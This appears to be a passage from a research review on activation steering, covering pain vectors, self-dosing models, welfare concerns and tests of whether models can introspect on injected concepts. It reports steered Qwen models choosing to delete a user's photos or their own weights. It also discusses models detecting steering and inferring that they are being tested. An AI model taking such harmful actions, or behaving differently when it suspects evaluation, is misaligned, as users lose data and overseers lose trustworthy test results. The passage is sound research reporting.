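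The resulting pain direction separated the two halves well in all 25 open models they tried. Its average cosine similarity with a fear direction was only 0.12, partly because the method subtracts fear sentences from the pain vector. When the researchers built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity was 0.58. Comparing the two vectors' effects is therefore a better control than comparing their angles.

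For that comparison, they gave three Qwen2.5 models a choice of two buttons with described effects. The models got nothing in return for pressing either button. They had first been trained so that they no longer answered every question about their states by denying that they had feelings. When steered with the pain vector, the two larger models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful button when steered with vectors of equal length.

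| Harmful button, and the alternative | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the user's photos; the other does nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Deletes the model's own weights; the other does nothing | 75% | 58% | 9% | 21% | 5% |
| Deletes the photos; the other turns on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Deletes the model's own weights; the other turns on a lamp | 88% | 36% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
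| Deletes the photos; the other deletes the user's spam | 94% | 61% | 16% | 19% | 0% |

Fear had no more effect than a random vector, so a threatening or unpleasant theme is not enough to produce the effect. Sadness explains much of the effect when the alternative is to do nothing. It differs clearly from the state being tested only when the alternative is a harmless action, such as turning on a lamp. Steering also damaged only some of the model's behavior. The steered model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and it almost never chose to send the user a false answer.

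The meaning of these choices is less clear. The model was not trying to relieve pain, because steering made it less likely to press a free button described as relieving pain (down from 86% to 56%). It did not clearly prefer harm either. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The vector may draw the model towards whichever button mentions destruction, without changing how it evaluates the outcome.

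Tagliabue and colleagues used a vector about 0.6 times as long as the activations, roughly twelve times the relative strength in the blackmail table. At half this strength, most choices stayed close to normal. At one and a half times this strength, choices depended on which button was described first. Insults and gaslighting from a user also activate the vector's direction, but the unsteered model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials following 140 such conversations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the vector can control these choices, but not that mistreatment would lead a model to choose the harmful button.

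In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) repeated part of the test in November. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no special training for the test, deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in 80% of trials when steered toward pain and 29% when steered toward sadness, so the effect does not depend on such training. In another version, the harmful button also promised relief and the alternative did nothing. The steered model chose to delete the photos in 92% of trials when that button came first and 16% when it came second. Both studies averaged over the two orders, which removes this bias from the comparison between vectors but hides how much individual choices depend on button order. When asked about their state, the models almost never named pain.

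### Models that dose themselves

In the experiments so far, the researcher chose the vector. Black and Bloom of UK AISI instead let Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B choose from 40 vectors, in a study published in June 2026. The vectors covered emotions, mental states such as "focused", real drugs, fictional drugs and a few other traits. Black and Bloom built each one from about 150 stories, following the method used for Claude. They did most of the work in two or three days at a hackathon, relying heavily on AI-written code, and warn that parts of it are rough.

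In free play, the models could take any vector, repeat it or clear it. Some runs presented the vectors as drugs, others as cognitive aids or simply as vectors, each with its own placebo arm. Both models most often took "creative", "focused" and "curious". A model's first choice comes before any steering, so it can reflect only the names and descriptions. Among later choices, which can also reflect the effects of steering, Qwen3-8B's share of negative vectors, such as "melancholic" and "dissociated", was about three times as high under real steering as under placebo, while Qwen3-32B's share did not clearly change.

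Qwen3-8B also took repeated doses far more often than the larger model, and returned to "melancholic" more than to several pleasant vectors. Black and Bloom treat redosing as a useful but imperfect sign of preference, since the default dose may have been too weak. Another possible explanation is that a vector for melancholy makes related words more likely, and the model has to write the vector's name to take another dose. Free play with meaningless labels, which they used in a different part of the study, would help separate a preference for the effect from a tendency to repeat the word.

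On school mathematics, the models never chose to use a vector in about 1,000 runs where it was optional. When the instructions required one, they nearly always complied, mostly picking vectors such as "focused" or "creative". This did not improve Qwen3-32B's performance and worsened Qwen3-8B's, so a vector's name does not guarantee that it improves the ability it names.

The models behaved differently when a simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Qwen3-8B then took a vector in up to 68% of runs, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 10%. Qwen3-8B's second most frequent choice was "dumbed_down", which it never took in free play. UK AISI describes this as self-medication and suggests that the vector may have served as an off-switch under pressure. However, the high rate occurred with a sarcastic user, and the rate was only about 10% with either an aggressive or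 a neutral one, so something in the sarcastic wording may matter more than pressure itself. Evidence for self-medication would also need to show that the vector reduced some measure of distress and that the model stopped taking it once it had worked.

### The welfare objection

If a perturbed run contained something like suffering, deleting the run and reloading the snapshot would remove the after-effects and the record, but the suffering would still have happened. A patient who forgets a painful operation was still in pain during it. This objection is more serious because an evaluator can start thousands of runs from the same snapshot. The button experiments alone included more than 44,000 trials, and the pain vector was active in a large share of them.

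A sceptic could argue that these results don't show that the models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to emotions in the assistant, the user and fictional characters, which suggests that they represent emotions in general rather than the model's own. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their vector may make the model play a character in pain. Distressed text is also weak evidence of feeling, because steering towards pain makes words such as "worthless" more likely, and Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote as if intoxicated even when given a placebo.

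The models also did not try to end the state. When Tagliabue and colleagues gave OLMo-2 32B an unexplained reset tool, it used the tool in 2% to 5% of turns under the pain vector and 7% to 9% under a random vector. The researchers suggest this may resemble the passivity of animals in inescapable pain. But if seeking relief and not seeking it both count as signs of pain, neither is strong evidence for it.

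These replies are evidence against suffering in the tested models, but they do not rule it out. Models that have learned to deny having feelings might ignore a reset tool just because of that training, and some philosophers hold that even unconscious pain could matter. Since the probability of suffering is uncertain and many precautions take little effort, the objection supports restraint more than it supports abandoning the method. An evaluator should have a specific question that requires a distress vector, and should not run thousands of trials just because it is easy.

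Tagliabue and colleagues commit to using the lowest dose with a measurable effect where possible, avoiding needlessly extreme scenarios, and keeping records so that nobody repeats a run by mistake. They use as few test items as the statistics allow. For a distress vector, using the lowest dose conflicts with the usual practice of raising the dose until the text becomes incoherent. An evaluator can stop at the first dose high enough to answer the question and leave higher doses untested.

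UK AISI added safeguards after early runs in which a vector for desperation produced confused and frightened text. In most parts of the study, a model received a vector only if it chose to take one, but models had no choice in the tests of whether they could identify a vector or in the mathematics runs that required a dose. The choice was a limited form of consent, because a model picking a vector by its name does not know what the vector will do. It may also be unable to change its mind, like the models that steered themselves into loops.

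The automatic monitor described earlier dealt with those loops, but it responds to broken text, so Claude's composed reasoning under "desperate" would not have triggered it. Fixed limits on dose and duration are a useful addition because they do not depend on visible signs.

Black and Bloom also recommend giving a model tools to end the session, letting it choose whether to take part in each experiment, and interviewing it after steering. Tagliabue and colleagues decided against a debriefing. They argue that a model cannot meaningfully take part in one, and that restarting the conversation would expose a new instance to the same material for an uncertain benefit.

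## Whether models can report that they have been perturbed

An evaluator can ask a steered model how it feels, but the answer is evidence about the model's internal state only if the answer draws directly on that state. A model steered towards sadness might write a gloomy letter and then report feeling sad because it inferred this from the letter, as any other reader could. Suggestion can also produce a report, as in UK AISI's self-dosing study, where a model sometimes wrote as though intoxicated after a placebo.

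### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, October 2025) describes a test called concept injection. The experimenter adds a vector representing a known concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer, which is rare for questions about a model's internal state.

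Lindsey made vectors for 50 words. The vector for "bread", for example, was the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" minus the average activations for 100 other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey steered the model from just before this question through the end of its answer.

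A model steered continuously toward the concept of bread might start writing about bread and only then conclude that it was the injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

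The result depended heavily on the settings. Success peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked better than 1 or 8. In later layers, the vector sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injection. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection for only 9 of 100. When Lindsey asked just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

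A perturbation can also make a report false. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, but it was wrong about where the word came from.

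### A general shift towards "yes"

Steering might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But a model gives "no" a very high probability on such questions, and steering may more easily change its answer to an unusual question about its own activations.

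A general bias towards answering yes seems to matter in smaller models. Ferrara reports that Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that such a bias could explain yes-or-no detection in Llama-3.1-8B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding by Victor Godet in Mistral-22B, where steering shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injection. However, Godet also found that the model beat chance on a detection task that didn't use a yes-or-no answer.

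*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used more demanding controls, asking questions that resembled the original one but whose answer was clearly no. At one layer and steering strength, the steered Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of trials to detect a feeling of having hands. It agreed in 16% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself.

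At some layers, including the one that produced the claims about hands, the model still answered "yes" more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any control question. Some of the detection therefore seems real, but using only easy factual questions as controls would overstate it. A better baseline is how often the model answers "yes" to an equally strange question at the same layer and dose.

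### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 injected concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the unsteered trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

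When they guessed wrong, both models tended to guess concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the vector represented. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". A model with partial access to the concept should produce near misses, such as "storm" for "lightning".

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer. It reported injections about as often as before, but when the injection was at later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less. Under continuous steering, correct guesses came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 15 to 43 words instead of about 12. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and that continued steering pushes the right word into the answer. A correct name is weak evidence of introspection, because steering a model towards bread makes it mention bread whether or not it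 introspects.

A model can also name the concept but get its source wrong. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, which accepts images, by adding the direction for a visual concept while the model processed a plain grey picture. At a range of layers, the model reported seeing the object in the picture and almost never reported an injection.

### How a perturbation becomes a report

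Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of features. By default, "gate" features in the later layers push the answer towards "No". Features soon after the injection layer, which they call evidence carriers, suppress the gates when a vector is added. Different carriers respond to different vector directions. If the suppression is strong enough, the model reports an injection.

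Returning the leading gates to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' steered values into unsteered runs made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of them. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, steering from the first concept towards the second and steering in the opposite direction both triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction.

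This makes a simple bias towards "yes" less plausible, but does not rule out a weaker one. Many of the gates are active around negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them might also make the model less likely to deny other things, such as having hands.

Training strongly affects whether a model reports what it detects. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In the OLMo family, reliable detection appeared only with preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection at a lower dose rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A low rate of reports may therefore partly reflect a learned habit of denying internal states.

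Asking the model where the change occurred, as in the ten-position test described earlier, avoids the yes-or-no problem. In that test, which Zou and colleagues published in September 2026, the model answered with a single label, so it had no altered text of its own to read. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

| Model | Named the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
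|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random directions of equal length gave results below chance, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the models' success. But the figures overstate typical performance, because Zou and colleagues had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. False alarms also depended on trivial details of the prompt. When the prompt labelled the positions with digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87% of unaltered runs.

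Detecting a change and locating it depended on different attention heads. Zou and colleagues combined outputs from two runs altered at different positions. The first run supplied the outputs of the heads that control whether the model reports a change, and the second supplied those of the one or two heads that select the position. The models named the second run's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the first run's in 3% to 5%.

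Locating a perturbation may not require much introspection, though. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe. Early in the model's training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when its training labels were shuffled.

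A perturbation therefore leaves an easily read trace in any network of this design. The model only has to learn to use that trace, which requires much less than a general ability to inspect its own computation. The added vector was also four times as long as a typical activation, far larger than in most steering experiments. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

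### Steering the cache and asking afterwards

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) perturbed only the model's key-value cache. They wrote a short exchange in advance and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B process it once with a concept vector and once without, which produced two caches for identical text. With the vector removed, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". Because the text was the same and the steering had stopped, any difference in that probability had to come from the stored keys and values.

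With no further information in the prompt, the probability was 0.2% from the clean cache and 0.3% from the steered one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Random noise of equal length produced almost no shift.

Part of the signal was also missing from the model's output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, as though each were the last layer. With a steered cache, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% shortly before the end of the network, then fell sharply in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar suppression in their two larger models.

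The cache also held some information about which concept had been added. The experimenters gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the output. It chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the right answer, but it also chose it in 43% of all trials. It almost never identified "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

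A prompt that works for one model can invalidate the test for another. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding the same explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the false alarm rate rose to 97%. Even in Qwen, steering sometimes shifted answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than it shifted answers about injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), in which models that detected injections could not reliably tell them apart from matched changes to the input text. A report of "something unusual" may therefore come from a general anomaly detector that does not distinguish internal causes from external ones.

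### Pain, sadness and fear

Ferrara applied this kind of test to the pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues, which strongly changes models' choices. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen tested both with and without an adapter that removes its trained denial of feelings. Each model carried out 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added a direction for pain, sadness or fear at every token of the task and the answer. In a new turn, the model had to choose the best description of any change: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional character, or nothing. Ferrara used four doses and three wordings of the question.

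The central comparison was between two versions of each conversation. In one, the software applied the vector again to the task and the answer before asking the question. In the other, the text-only condition, the model processed the same words with no vector anywhere. The model therefore saw its own altered answer in both, and any additional correct reports in the first had to come from the internal state. Several other controls covered different explanations:

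| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sham run | How often the model reports a change when there is none |
| Random directions that disrupt the output as much as the pain direction, to within 3% | Whether the model notices disruption in general |
| Text only | What the model infers from its own altered words |
| Steered model judging a neutral passage presented as someone else's | How far steering colours every judgement about emotion |
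| Unsteered model reading the steered answer as someone else's | How visible the emotion is in the text |

The models almost never reported the state. Ferrara compared 108 combinations of model, emotion, dose and wording, each with 120 tasks. In 106 combinations, the model never named the right emotion with the vector present on a task where it failed to name it from the text alone. In each of the other two, it did so on one task. Qwen2.5-32B, tested separately, never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector.

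One result suggested that a model can detect a perturbation without identifying it. At the highest dose, when asked a question modelled on Lindsey's, Llama reported some change in 8 of 120 tasks with the vector present but not with it absent. In no task did it report a change only when the vector was absent. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's account, though the effect was small and appeared only under these conditions.

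Ferrara repeated the test with the vector active throughout the question and the report, in case the models had failed because it was off while they answered. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but with the same steering it also found pain in 38.3% of the neutral passages. Without this control, the first result would have looked like successful self-report.

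Results for other states were more mixed. In 6 of 20 comparisons, models named sadness or fear more often when describing themselves than when judging the neutral passage. The largest gap was in Qwen2.5-7B, which named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements of the passage. At that dose, most answers no longer followed the required format, so another model labelled them.

Ferrara steered Llama towards a topic, such as the ocean, and asked it which of two topics it had been steered towards. At the higher doses, Llama chose correctly in 88% to 97% of trials. It did equally well when it was given only the text of its answers, because those answers had been about the steered topic.

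The text-only condition can understate how much the answers reveal, so an outside reader is a stricter test. At the highest dose, models in this condition named pain in 5 of 1,800 reports. An unsteered model reading the same answers as someone else's work found pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. The emotion was often visible in the text, but the models rarely attributed it to themselves.

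### A state that probes can read

The information was still present when the models gave their reports. A linear probe applied to the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 58% to 77% on activations from the text-only runs.

Ferrara also trained a small adapter to report the state. The training conversations had identical text in every condition, so the adapter could learn the answer only from the activations. After training on 80 tasks, the models named the right emotion in every test on 40 new tasks, while the untrained models never did on the same material. This shows that the questionnaire could register a correct report, so the missing reports were not due to a fault in the procedure.

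The adapter changes the weights of the attention layers, so training may have created the ability to report feelings rather than uncovered one that the untrained models already had. Such an adapter also works more like a detector for known vectors than like general introspection. When Ferrara trained an adapter on six directions and tested it on five others, Qwen named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time.

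Differences in models and methods may partly explain why Ferrara's success rate differs from Lindsey's 20%. Lindsey tested Claude models, used words that mostly did not name emotions, and searched for the best layer and dose. Ferrara's main runs used one layer in open models with at most 32 billion parameters. All of these models are well behind current ones, whose success rates may be different.

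### Self-report as an outcome measure

A model's report of a perturbation is much more informative than its failure to report one. Suppose a model reports 20% of perturbations and gives a false alarm in 3% of unperturbed runs, the highest rate still plausible after no false alarms in 100 trials. If half of all runs are perturbed, a report raises the probability of a perturbation from 50% to 87%, while the absence of a report lowers it only to 45%.

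A model's denial that anything changed is poor evidence that a perturbation had no effect or that its effects have worn off. In one of Ferrara's experiments, Qwen2.5-32B made 373 harmful choices under the pain vector and did not report a change after any of them. For the same reason, a model's statement that it feels nothing cannot settle the welfare question.

An evaluator who uses self-report should measure what the internal state adds:

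(rate of correct reports with the state present) − (rate from the altered text alone).

If a model reports sadness in 40% of runs with the state present and in 37% when it has only the text to go on, the state contributes 3 percentage points. If the vector stays on during the question, the evaluator should also subtract the rate at which the steered model finds sadness in neutral text written by others. One-token forced-choice answers help because the model cannot read its own report while writing it. A model with a trained adapter can serve as a positive control, but its reports do not show what the original model would have reported.

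Behaviour and probes should remain the main measures of whether a perturbation worked, although a probe can detect a state that the model does not use.

Detection also matters when nobody asks the model to report it. Evaluators steer models to make them less likely to recognize a test, but a model that notices the steering might infer that it is being tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results show that a model's denial in its output does not rule out detection, so evaluators should also look for signs of it in the intermediate layers.
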